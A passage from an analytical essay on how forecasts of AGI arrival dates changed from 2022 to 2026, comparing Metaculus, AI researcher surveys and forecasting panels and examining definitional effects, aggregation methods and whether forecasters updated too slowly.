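About two thirds of the shift in the Metaculus community's forecast date for strong AGI came before ChatGPT's release. The date moved about 17 years earlier between spring and October 2022, and about 9 years earlier still in the following months. For weak AGI, about 85% of the shift came before the release.

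As a proportion of the remaining wait, the forecast for strong AGI moved about equally before and after ChatGPT. The wait halved in the roughly six months before ChatGPT's release and halved again in the roughly six months afterwards, which included the release of GPT-4. The second fall was smaller in years only because the date was already much closer. The wait for weak AGI fell by 72% before ChatGPT and by 51% after it.

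ChatGPT and GPT-4 therefore can't have started the fall, though they may well have continued it. One commenter on Chris_Leong's post explained why a public release might matter to people who weren't following AI research closely. To them, news about AI had sounded as breathless as promotion for cryptocurrency scams, and only trying the models themselves let them tell a system that worked, like GPT-4, from one that didn't, like IBM's Watson.

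### The models that commentators credit

Under the same post, the commenter Gabe M plotted the history of the forecast date for the strong question. The writer gwern, known for essays on what happens as neural networks get larger, saw an upside-down V in the plot. The date had drifted later throughout 2021, then dropped "like a stone" in 2022 and 2023.

If the drop had begun in or after February 2022, gwern wrote, several new models could explain it:

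- Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that beat larger ones by training on more data;
- PaLM, a very large language model from Google;
- Gato, the DeepMind system that could handle many kinds of task;
- Flamingo, a DeepMind model that answered questions about images;
- DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator.

But the turn seemed to come in December 2021, and gwern couldn't remember anything pivotal from that month. Another commenter, dsj, thought the data were too noisy to identify a month, since some forecasts from early 2022 were later than those from late 2021. dsj suggested that one pivotal development around then might have been chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning step by step.

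The medians in the table suggest that the new models are a more likely cause of the drop than something in December. If the median date was still mid-2057 in the spring of 2022, most of the drop came after that, and all five models appeared between late March and mid-May. This explanation also fits the reasons XPT teams and Lifland gave in 2022, before ChatGPT, for earlier dates.

This conclusion still rests on timing alone. The models came out within weeks of each other, so we can't tell from the date of the fall how much each contributed, and Metaculus doesn't require forecasters to give reasons. The number of forecasters on the weak question also grew from about 20 in its early days to 747 by spring 2023, so newcomers may account for part of the fall.

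Metaculus forecasts also didn't always agree with each other. Christopher King, another commenter, noted that users expected 42.6 months between weak AGI and superintelligence. Yet the medians for weak and strong AGI were about eight years apart, and superintelligence should come no earlier than strong AGI. Medians from separate questions needn't be perfectly consistent, particularly when different people answer them. But a mismatch this large suggests that few users had compared their answers, so a single Metaculus date deserves less trust than the number of forecasters might imply.

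### Little net change between GPT-4 and March 2026

Gabe M also fitted straight lines to the history of the strong question. Over the whole record, the forecast date moved 5.5 years earlier for every year that passed, and at that rate it would match the current date in October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onwards gave a rate of 16 years per year and a match on 31 October 2023. dsj pointed out in reply that the choice of model can decide the conclusion in advance.

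The median stopped falling soon afterwards. Longterm Wiki's copy of the question from 15 March 2026 shows a median of September 2032, 11 months later than the spring 2023 median. During those three years OpenAI released o1 and o3, and many stronger models followed.

The forecast wait shrank from 8.5 years to 6.5, a slightly more optimistic outlook on AI progress, but this is a small change compared with the fall of 2022.

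The two dates are too far apart to isolate the effect of reasoning models. The median could have moved earlier after o3 and then back again during 2025, when Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later. Turnover among forecasters is also a bigger problem over three years than over one. About 1,800 people had forecast on the question by March 2026, up from 314 in October 2022, so at least four fifths of them joined in between.

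Users had voted on which developments would most affect the date. A Chinese war with Taiwan received the most votes, with 84, ahead of strong regulation by the US government, with 52. In January 2023, Samotsvety had also identified such a war as a major uncertainty.

### AI researchers moved after ChatGPT

AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks about two milestones:

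- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labour means that machines could do the same for every occupation.

Both are about what is feasible, not what companies have adopted. The HLMI question also assumes that no major disruption holds back science.

Each respondent gives three pairs, each with a year and a probability. The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year at which the average reaches 50%. The table combines the dates in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) with the number of respondents in each survey.

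| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | – | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* originally gave 2059 as the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The organisers later made small changes to their code and data cleaning, which moved the date to 2060.

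Researchers answered the 2022 survey between 12 June and 3 August, after all five of gwern's models had appeared. Their HLMI date was only a year earlier than in 2016, while the Metaculus median fell by 17 years between that spring and October. Either the new models impressed researchers less than Metaculus users, or something besides the models lowered the Metaculus median. The researchers' date then moved 13 years earlier over the 15 months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The common view that those two releases shortened forecasts therefore fits researchers better than Metaculus, though many other things could have influenced researchers in 15 months.

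The survey did not ask researchers why they changed their dates, but they don't seem to have become much more convinced that AI progress was accelerating or would accelerate itself. The share who thought progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it rose only from 56% to 60%. In both years, the median researcher saw an "about even" chance that AI that does nearly all research would soon make technological progress more than ten times as fast.

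### One proportional cut behind three different revisions

Researchers' forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, nearly four times as far as their forecast for HLMI. Grace and colleagues found an average change of only one year for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good history essay.

The expected wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 to 93, both cuts of about 35%. The same cut would reduce a wait of six and a half years in mid-2022 to just over four in October 2023, moving the expected date about a year earlier. Most of the narrower tasks were expected in less than ten years, so their average change is roughly what a general cut of a third would produce. However, 11 of the 32 tasks moved later. AI Impacts also reported much larger changes for some milestones, including a 25-year change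 for the full automation of AI researchers' own jobs.

Part of the change in the forecast date for full automation may be noise. The date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, for no obvious reason, then 48 years earlier by 2023, which leaves it 20 years earlier than in 2016. Only 774 people answered this question in 2023. If the same share of respondents received it in 2022, about 200 answered it that year.

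### Same questions, mostly new respondents

The organisers kept the questions almost identical but invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six conferences and journals in 2023. At most 738 of the 2,778 people in the 2023 survey could have taken part in the 2022 one, so at least 73% were new.

Several checks suggest that the change of respondents wasn't the main cause of the revision. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had published in the added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. Geography made more difference, with people who had undergraduate degrees from Asia expecting HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, the preprint of the same paper). But even a 20-percentage-point rise in their share of respondents would have moved the combined date by only about two years.

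People who expect AGI soon may be more willing to answer such a survey. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers tried to limit this bias by writing to about 20,000 researchers individually, describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, and paying people to respond. Any remaining bias that was equally strong in both rounds would make both dates too early but have little effect on the difference between them. Response rates were similar, at 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, which gives no sign that ChatGPT greatly changed who responded.

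The form of the question has a large effect on the answers. In 2023, half the respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and their combined 50% date was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined 50% date was 34 years away. This gap is larger than the 13-year revision. But the organisers used both forms in both rounds, and even the 34-year estimate is shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years from 2022. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, a change as large as the one between rounds would be very unlikely if opinion had stayed the same (*p* = 0.0001).

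The forecast also depends on how analysts summarise the answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the questions about tasks and occupations, and puts the chance of automating them all at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Readers who compare this 20% with the headline figure of 50% for HLMI by 2047 might think researchers had become far more doubtful.

### The survey of December 2024

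AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers for its fourth survey in December 2024, three months after o1-preview and the same month o3 was announced. The organisers published the results in 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". That suggests the main dates moved earlier again, but doesn't establish by how many years or whether reasoning models were the cause.

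Researchers' forecast for at least one milestone probably didn't move earlier. Todd reports that the median researcher in this survey expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The 2023 survey's estimate for the same milestone was 27 years, or about 2050. The four-year difference may come from the method, since the 2023 figure is from an average of fitted curves and Todd describes a median. Even so, there is no sign that o1 made researchers expect such a result much sooner. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

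### Comparing the groups

The table sets these revisions beside those of the elite groups. A percentage in the revision column is the change in the remaining wait.

| Group and question | First forecast | Second forecast | Months between | Revision | Same wording? | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***2022 to 2023*** | | | | | | |
| Metaculus, strong AGI | spring 2022: mid-2057 | spring 2023: October 2031 | 12 | 26 years earlier (−76%) | yes | no, open to anyone |
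| AI researchers, HLMI | mid-2022: 2060 | October 2023: 2047 | 15 | 13 years earlier (−35%) | yes | mostly new |
| AI researchers, full automation | mid-2022: 2164 | October 2023: 2116 | 15 | 48 years earlier (−35%) | yes | mostly new |
| Samotsvety, AGI by late 2042 | September 2022: 32% | January 2023: about 50% | 4 | +0.75 log-odds | no | mostly |
| Lifland, AGI | July 2022: 2050 | January 2024: 2038 | 18 | 12 years earlier (−48%) | roughly | yes |
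| Kokotajlo, AGI | early 2022: 2029 | December 2022: 2027 | about 10 | 2 years earlier (−38%) | roughly | yes |
| Good Judgment, APS systems by 2070 | September 2022: 67.5% | May 2023: 80% | 8 | +0.66 log-odds | yes | no, others joined |
| XPT superforecasters, explosive growth by 2100 | October 2022: 2.75% | winter 2022–23: 3% | 1 to 4 | +0.09 log-odds | yes | partly |
| ***Between the periods*** | | | | | | |
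| Metaculus, strong AGI | spring 2023: October 2031 | March 2026: September 2032 | 35 | 11 months later (−24%) | yes | no, open to anyone |
| ***2025 to 2026*** | | | | | | |
| LEAP superforecasters, AI's impact by 2040 | summer 2025: 7.50 | spring 2026: 7.89 | 9 | +0.39 levels | yes | yes |
| LEAP experts, AI's impact by 2040 | summer 2025: 7.86 | spring 2026: 8.06 | 9 | +0.20 levels | yes | yes |
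| Kokotajlo, AGI | January 2025: 2027 | January 2026: December 2030 | 12 | over 3 years later | roughly | yes |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | January 2026: December 2030 | August 2026: before spring 2029 | 7 | at least 22 months earlier (about −50%) | nearly | yes |
| Sentinel, superhuman AI | earlier forecast: 2031 | November 2026: about 2028 | unclear | 3 years earlier (−65%) | unclear | unclear |

Only the LEAP rows keep both the wording and the people fixed for a whole panel, and they aren't about AGI dates.

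From 2022 to 2023, the Metaculus community made the largest revision to an ordinary AGI date. Its forecast moved earlier by twice as many years as researchers' forecast for HLMI. This cut the remaining wait by about three quarters, compared with about a third for researchers. Samotsvety might have moved as fast for a few months. By a rough estimate, its median may have come about 20 years closer between September and January.

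Measured in log-odds, several of the other groups moved by similar amounts. A straight line between researchers' 2022 figures gives about a 33% chance of HLMI by 2047, and the 2023 survey gives 50%. That is a rise of 0.70 in log-odds, between Good Judgment's 0.66 and Samotsvety's 0.75. The true rise for researchers may be nearer 0.5, because a curve that rises faster at first would put the 2022 chance above 33%. Each number has its own weakness, but all are consistent with the groups treating the evidence of 2022 and 2023 as favouring earlier AGI by roughly two to one. Much of the variation in how many years their forecasts moved would then come from where each group started.

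Metaculus would remain an exception. In spring 2022, its forecasters' median date for AGI was mid-2057. If they thought AGI had the same chance of arriving each year until it arrived, that median implied a 17% chance by October 2031. A year later they gave that date 50%, a rise of 1.6 in log-odds, about twice the change in the other groups. The 17% depends on that assumption, and new users may account for some of the rise.

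In 2025 and 2026, the small groups that publish running updates revised their dates fastest. In seven months, Kokotajlo roughly halved his estimate of the time left until AGI, even before the November update from Lifland and colleagues. Sentinel cut its estimate by about two thirds. The Metaculus figure from March 2026 predates METR's report on Anthropic by months, so it can't show whether the wider community reacted less to the same news.

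Within LEAP, superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, partly because they started lower on the scale and had more room to rise. But they also closed a larger share of the distance to the top level, 16% compared with 9% for experts.

Nobody has shown that experts moved faster than superforecasters in 2022 and 2023, so the LEAP result can't be called a reversal in which experts reacted first to ChatGPT and superforecasters caught up later. AI researchers and Good Judgment's superforecasters changed their forecasts by about the same amount in log-odds in that period, though they answered different questions and the panels changed. On the one question that the XPT repeated, the experts' median fell instead of rising.

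## How much of the change came from new definitions

Superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put the arrival of advanced AI at 2060. In 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel put the arrival of AGI at 2047. The two groups answered different questions, so the 13-year difference can't be read simply as a revision.

| | XPT, 2022 | LEAP, 2026 | Effect on LEAP's date |
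|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | four skills: conversation, wide knowledge, interview-level programming, one Atari game | better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | later |
| Unusual tests | two-hour adversarial Turing test; *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | none | earlier |
| Physical tasks | none | none | no effect |
| Cost | no limit | at most five times human labour | later |
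| Availability | publicly known | on sale | slightly later |
| Who decides | anyone who checks the four criteria | more than half of the panel | probably later |
| Condition | none | assumes it happens before 2100 | earlier |

The condition is the easiest difference to correct for. Without it, LEAP's superforecasters give a 50% chance by about 2054, which leaves six years of the 13-year gap.

Most of the other differences should have made LEAP's date later. A system with the XPT's four skills could still be a poor accountant, and a system that did every office job well might be too expensive to qualify. Superforecasters who gave an earlier date for a harder milestone had probably shifted their views by more than six years. But removing the XPT's unusual tests should have made LEAP's date earlier. Someone who said 2060 because no developer would bother with *Montezuma's Revenge* could say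 2047 on LEAP without having changed their mind about AI.

The answer also depends on which 2022 forecast is the starting point. In the XPT's follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the world as much. The forecast from LEAP's superforecasters implies about 60% by 2070, if it has the same shape as the experts' forecast. That would be a rise of 2.3 in log-odds, three times Samotsvety's revision. But this comparison exaggerates the change, because human labour includes plumbing and nursing, which LEAP leaves out. The superforecasters may have moved their dates by a few years or by several decades, and the published dates don't allow a much narrower estimate.

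### Different wording, same people

XPT participants answered both questions within a few months, so their answers show how much wording alone can matter. In the table, the probability they gave to advanced AI by 2070 is estimated from a straight line between their median date (50%) and the end of their 90% range (95%).

| Median forecasts | Advanced AI by 2070 | AGI by 2070 | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
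| Superforecasters | about 58% | 13% | 2.2 |
| All experts | about 71% | 25% | 2.0 |
| AI experts only | about 70% | 20% | 2.2 |

The gap is nearly the same in all three groups, so it probably comes from the questions rather than one group's way of thinking. A change of respondents doesn't seem to explain it either, since Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who later answered the survey had also put advanced AI at 2060. The survey's looser conditions may explain some of the gap.

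AI researchers' forecasts show a similar effect. In 2023 their date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). That gap was about five times the 13 years by which their HLMI date had moved since 2022. Neither question was about adoption, although Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay.

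Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the survey for AI Impacts, argues that the two questions should in principle get the same answer, because an occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks. He also notes that only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the full automation question comes after several questions about particular occupations. Someone who has just considered surgeons and truck drivers may find it harder to imagine machines doing every job. Neither difference seems large enough to justify a 69-year gap. Researchers gave full automation a 20% chance by 2051 and HLMI about 52%, a difference of about 1.5 in log-odds.

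The effect of asking for a year instead of a probability can be measured the same way. Researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 20 years, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%. The difference is 0.85 in log-odds, which is larger than the whole revision between 2022 and 2023.

Samotsvety's forecasts provide a smaller example. In September 2022, the same eleven members gave transformative AI an 81% chance by 2100 and AGI, as the FTX Foundation defined it, a 73% chance. The group's forecast for AGI by 2100 rose to 81% in January 2023, so the gap between the two September forecasts was as large as the change after four months of new evidence. Samotsvety had asked members to assume that no catastrophe would come before transformative AI, but had not asked them to assume this for AGI. A 10% chance of an earlier catastrophe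 would explain the whole gap, since 90% of 81% is about 73%.

### Different people, same wording

Forecasters can also disagree widely about nearly the same definition. Samotsvety gave the FTX Foundation's AGI a 32% chance within 20 years. Within a few months of that forecast, the XPT superforecasters gave a nearly identical definition only 13% by 2070, a deadline 28 years later than Samotsvety's. Linear interpolation between Samotsvety's two figures gives about 52% by 2070. The difference between 52% and 13% is 2.0 in log-odds, almost as large as the difference between the XPT's own two questions.

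The superforecasters' survey counted either cheap AI that could replace human labour or an equally profound transformation, while Samotsvety's version counted only the transformation. The broader definition should have raised the superforecasters' figure.

Samotsvety's ties to effective altruism don't explain the gap. The forecasts of the five members who had not been heavily involved in the movement before joining imply about a 51% chance of AGI by 2070, and even the most doubtful of the eleven gave it a 45% chance by 2100. The way each group worked may have mattered more. Samotsvety had spent several meetings on a long report about advanced AI, while the superforecasters answered a survey after a tournament that also covered nuclear weapons and pandemics. In May 2023, a different panel of superforecasters, working for Good Judgment, put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, so the survey's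 13% isn't a reliable guide to what superforecasters generally believed.

This supports Sarma and colleagues' view that definitions cause some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. They observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Same wording, different times

New definitions can't explain a change in forecasts when the question's wording stays the same. Six series kept their wording: Metaculus's question on strong AGI, the surveys of AI researchers, Good Judgment's question on power-seeking AI, the XPT's question on explosive growth, LEAP's impact rating, and the AI Futures Project's 2026 dates for automated coders and superhuman AI researchers. Forecasters moved towards earlier or more consequential AI in all of them except the XPT's, where superforecasters barely changed their forecasts.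 The Metaculus median did drift slightly later after spring 2023.

In one of these series, Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need. He kept the same milestone but changed his mind about how much ability it would take, so this was a real revision, though it might look like a change of definition. Lifland and colleagues also kept the milestone unchanged when they switched to coding uplift in August.

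The table compares the effects of wording and of group with the revisions in those series that allow a calculation in log-odds.

| What differs | Comparison | Size in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | XPT superforecasters, advanced AI and AGI by 2070 | 2.2 |
| Wording | AI researchers, HLMI and full automation by 2051 | 1.5 |
| Form of question | AI researchers, asked for a year or a probability | 0.85 |
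| Group | Samotsvety and XPT superforecasters, AGI by 2070 | 2.0 |
| Time | Metaculus, strong AGI, 2022 to 2023 | 1.6 |
| Time | AI researchers, HLMI, 2022 to 2023 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Time | Good Judgment, 2022 to 2023 | 0.66 |
| Time | XPT superforecasters, explosive growth, winter 2022–23 | 0.09 |

Changing the definition can therefore shift a forecast two or three times as much as a typical revision does. All these figures depend on assumptions about the shape of a forecast, such as a straight line, but errors of a few tenths would not reverse their order.

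The revisions by the Metaculus community, AI researchers and Kokotajlo remain after accounting for changes in definition, as does the rise in LEAP's impact ratings. Good Judgment's question wording stayed the same, but much of its revision may be due to the forecasters who joined. Samotsvety's rise of 0.75 is smaller than several of the wording effects, so it can't be used to measure how much its members' views changed, though their own explanations make it likely that they moved towards earlier dates. The superforecasters' 13-year difference should not count as a revision.

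### Combining the answers

A published date can also change when analysts summarise the same answers differently. Adamczewski's merged forecast for tasks and occupations reaches 50% in 2073, 26 years later than the same survey's figure for HLMI.

Almost all of those 26 years come from merging the questions. Adamczewski also took the median of the individual forecasts for each year, whereas the survey's organisers took the average. But the two methods give similar 50% dates for each question alone and differ much more at the extremes. The median gives a narrower range because a minority with very early or very late dates has less influence on it.

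The median has its own weakness, because when opinion splits into two camps of similar size, a few people changing their minds can move it a long way. Adamczewski found that most researchers' forecasts for full automation by 2080 or 2100 were close to either 0% or 100%. Suppose 51 of 100 people answer 5% and the other 49 answer 95%. The median is 5% and the average is 49%. If two people switch from 5% to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the average rises only to 51%.

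Other ways of combining forecasts are more sensitive to extreme views. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 0.1% and 10%, and 1% and 10%. Their plain averages are almost the same, at 5.05% and 5.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.0% for the first pair and 3.2% for the second. If a very doubtful forecaster moved from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase, the group's forecast would barely change under a plain average but would triple under the geometric mean.

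None of this undermines the revisions that survive, because the organisers combined the answers the same way each time. Selective reporting is a bigger danger. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six of them mentioned only HLMI, whose date had moved 13 years, and left out the other milestone, whose date had moved 48 years. The seventh mentioned both.

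### Who answered

Even in a small and fairly uniform group, a change in which forecasters are included can look like a revision when no one has changed an answer. Samotsvety's combined forecast of a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years falls to 26% if it includes only the five members without an earlier background in effective altruism. The difference is 0.29 in log-odds, nearly two fifths as large as the group's later revision.

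Tracking individual forecasters avoids this problem but can bring back the problem of wording. FutureSearch plotted how several well-known forecasters changed their dates and put them all under one definition: most purely cognitive labour is automatable at better quality, speed and cost than people offer. It admitted that this was "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. The plot still shows which direction each person moved, provided that person kept to one milestone, but it is less useful for judging which of two forecasters expects AGI sooner.

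### Whether definitions are getting harder or easier

People who study AGI disagree about which way its definition has shifted. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) described how people have long redefined what sets them apart from machines whenever a program achieved it, as happened with chess, Go and chatbots. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now talk about AGI mean superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

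If definitions become more demanding in this way, a forecaster whose expectations about AI never changed would give later and later dates for "AGI". Published dates would then understate how much forecasters had changed their expectations. The change from the XPT's definition, which used four skills, to LEAP's, which covers every occupation, fits this argument. So does the change from Kokotajlo's November 2023 forecast, which was for automating 99% of remote jobs, to the AI Futures Project's current milestone of matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

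Demanding definitions aren't new. AI Impacts has asked since 2016 about machines that beat human workers at every task, and the FTX Foundation's 2022 definition was arguably harder to meet than LEAP's because it covered physical work. The trend toward stricter definitions is clear only if the comparison starts with the XPT's question.

The opposite argument is that people have begun to count existing models as AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In an undated note, Matuschak called GPT-4 a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" that matched or beat a well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally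 thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

A forecaster who adopted this looser usage would give an earlier date without expecting anything new from AI. The risk is greatest where people's judgement settles the question, as in LEAP's survey. LEAP's forecasts show little sign of this so far. In spring 2026 its experts implied only about a 20% chance that the panel would recognise AGI by 2039, so few of them can have thought that the models of that time nearly qualified. But GPT-6 Astra came out four months after that survey closed, and the panel may have become more willing to call a model AGI since then.

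Some tests also get harder while their wording stays the same. Judges in an adversarial Turing test learn how current chatbots behave, so a machine that would have fooled judges in 2022 may not fool judges in 2026.

### Where current models stand on the older criteria

The XPT's question requires one system to meet all four criteria. Hadshar ranks it as harder than Metaculus's question about weak AGI and easier than the one about strong AGI.

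Two of the four criteria, question-answering and programming, now look easy, and one team in the XPT had already expected them to be met sooner than the others. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, and 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath. It also scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical command-line work. The XPT's criteria use different tests, but a model this strong would almost certainly solve interview-level programming problems.

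The evidence on the Turing test is mixed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, then picked which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it over the real person 73% of the time. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) removed the time limit and tested GPT-4, which fooled only one participant. Because the two experiments also used different models, they can't show how much longer conversations help the judges.

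A newer experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), ran the test in Finnish, which its organisers expected to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. That is about what guessing would produce, though 36 games are too few to rule out a true accuracy of almost two thirds. None of these experiments matches the XPT's criterion of reliably passing a two-hour adversarial test.

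*Montezuma's Revenge* remains difficult for a different reason. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and learning programs usually choose one action every four frames, so the XPT's limit of 100 hours of play allows about 5.4 million actions. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) introduced a method that reached a non-trivial score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for an older method. If each step is one action, 20 million steps are about 370 hours of play.

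General-purpose models may well learn faster. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on unfamiliar games whose goals the player must work out without instructions. According to the AGI Society, the score rose to 99.9% when the test software preserved the model's reasoning between moves, and the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This suggests that the model could learn an old Atari game within 100 hours. But ARC-AGI-3 is a different game, and an XPT team had warned that the question might never resolve if researchers chose a different one.

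These results also come from several systems, so they don't satisfy a question about a single system. GPT-4.5 took the Turing test, a specialised program played Atari and GPT-6 Astra played the newer games. The AGI Society makes a similar point about OpenAI, whose more capable internal model produced a mathematical proof that GPT-6 Astra only helped to verify.

Metaculus's weak AGI question also combines easy criteria with awkward ones. Matuschak thought a specially trained version of GPT-4 could already meet the first three of the question's four criteria, and that speed was the obstacle to the fourth, playing *Montezuma's Revenge*. The strong question also requires a robot to assemble a model car, so better language models alone can't resolve it. GPT-6 Astra's published results cover reasoning, programming and computer use, not physical assembly.

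As of late 2026, the main obstacles to the XPT's milestone seem to be a long Turing test and a demonstration on one particular game. A superforecaster who knew this and still gave 2047 for LEAP's AGI would have to think LEAP's milestone is far harder than the XPT's. This suggests that the apparent 13-year revision understates the real one. The Forecasting Research Institute could test this by asking LEAP's superforecasters the XPT's question in its original wording.

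## Whether the forecasters moved too slowly

Most revisions from 2022 to 2024 moved AGI earlier. If forecasters could have predicted these revisions, they should have made them sooner. Carlsmith made this argument in 2023 about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Many people became much more worried after trying GPT-4, although they could have predicted that AI would improve that much. Carlsmith admitted to a version of the same mistake, because he had expected language models to improve fast but was still surprised when he used the new ones.

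### What consistency requires

As with the XPT sceptics' forecasts of catastrophe, a consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of those they expect to hold later. Suppose Dana gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance. She is 80% sure that next year's models will impress her enough to raise this to 30%, and if they disappoint her she will drop to 10%. The average of her expected forecasts is

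0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%.

Dana should therefore say 26% now. She can consistently stay at 20% only if she expects a smaller rise, for example to 22.5%, because 0.8 × 22.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 20%. She will then probably still revise upwards next year. A consistent forecaster can expect to revise upwards more often than downwards, as long as rare large falls balance the frequent small rises so that the average expected change is zero.

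Several upward revisions in a row are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster moved too slowly. A forecaster with an 80% chance of revising upwards each year will do so five years in a row about a third of the time. The total size of the increase is more informative. Carlsmith points out that nobody should see more than a 50% chance that their probability for something will later double.

The same limit applies to the Metaculus community's revision, which raised its estimated chance of AGI by October 2031 from roughly 17% to 50% in a year. A consistent forecaster at 17% would have given at most a 34% chance that their forecast would ever reach 50%, and a one-in-three event is not enough to show that the forecasters moved too slowly.

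### Each year without AGI

But each year without AGI should by itself move a median date later, as the invented forecasts near the start showed, and lower the probability for any fixed deadline. A forecaster who thinks in January 2023 that AGI is 20 years away at the median, with the same chance of arriving each year, should give it a 36% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. Three years later, with no AGI and no other news, the same yearly chance gives 29%. A forecaster who still says 36% in January 2026 must have seen evidence that raised the log-odds by about 0.32, which is over two fifths of Samotsvety's revision.

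This also means that a rational forecast can drift steadily in a predictable direction. A comment on *Is Metaculus slow to update* gives the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day and asking whether a zero will appear within ten days. The chance starts at 65%. If no zero appears, it falls every day until it reaches 0%, even though every forecast was correct.

For AGI, the passage of time can explain a slow drift towards later dates, but not the moves towards earlier ones. Those needed news.

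### Shared surprises

The news may simply have been surprising. Even a forecaster who reasons well can be greatly surprised three or four times in a row by developments that suggest AGI will come earlier, especially when one advance causes several of them.

That several groups revised together is also weak evidence that they moved too slowly, because Metaculus users, AI researchers and Samotsvety were all watching the same language models. Suppose each of three groups had a one-in-three chance of a large upward revision. All three would revise upwards one time in 27 if their evidence were independent, but one time in three if a single event would move them all.

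*Is Metaculus slow to update* tested for slow updating across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If forecasters react too slowly, a rise one day should tend to be followed by another rise the next. On most questions, a rise tended to be followed by a small fall instead. On the busiest questions, changes on successive days had a slight positive correlation, perhaps 0.1, though the writer was not fully convinced it was real. The result is evidence against generally slow updating on the site, but a test of daily changes can't detect an error that takes years to correct.

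A steady trend can even be a sign of over-reaction. In a comment on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”*, one reader imagined someone who hears several people announce in turn that they have come to believe something. Each announcement is a reason to move a little toward that belief. But if they are all relying on the same evidence, the listener may count it many times and overshoot, and should move back instead of jumping ahead to where the trend seems to lead. This could have happened with AGI forecasts, because one XPT team had cited other forecasters' revisions in the case for earlier dates.

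The trend toward earlier dates did not last among individual forecasters either. According to *a visualization of changing agi timelines 2023 2026*, most brought their dates forward in 2023 and 2024, but several then joined Kokotajlo and Lifland in moving them later. Anyone who extended the trend at the end of 2024 would have got the direction of the next revision wrong.

### A formal test and the data it needs

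Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence a forecaster saw. It compares two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability.
- Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

For a rational forecaster, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. For example, the chance that two fair coins both land heads starts at 25%, so uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero, and movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the uncertainty at the start.

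Too much movement in a forecast suggests that people over-react to news or forget what they knew before, while too little suggests that they under-react or cling to their first opinion.

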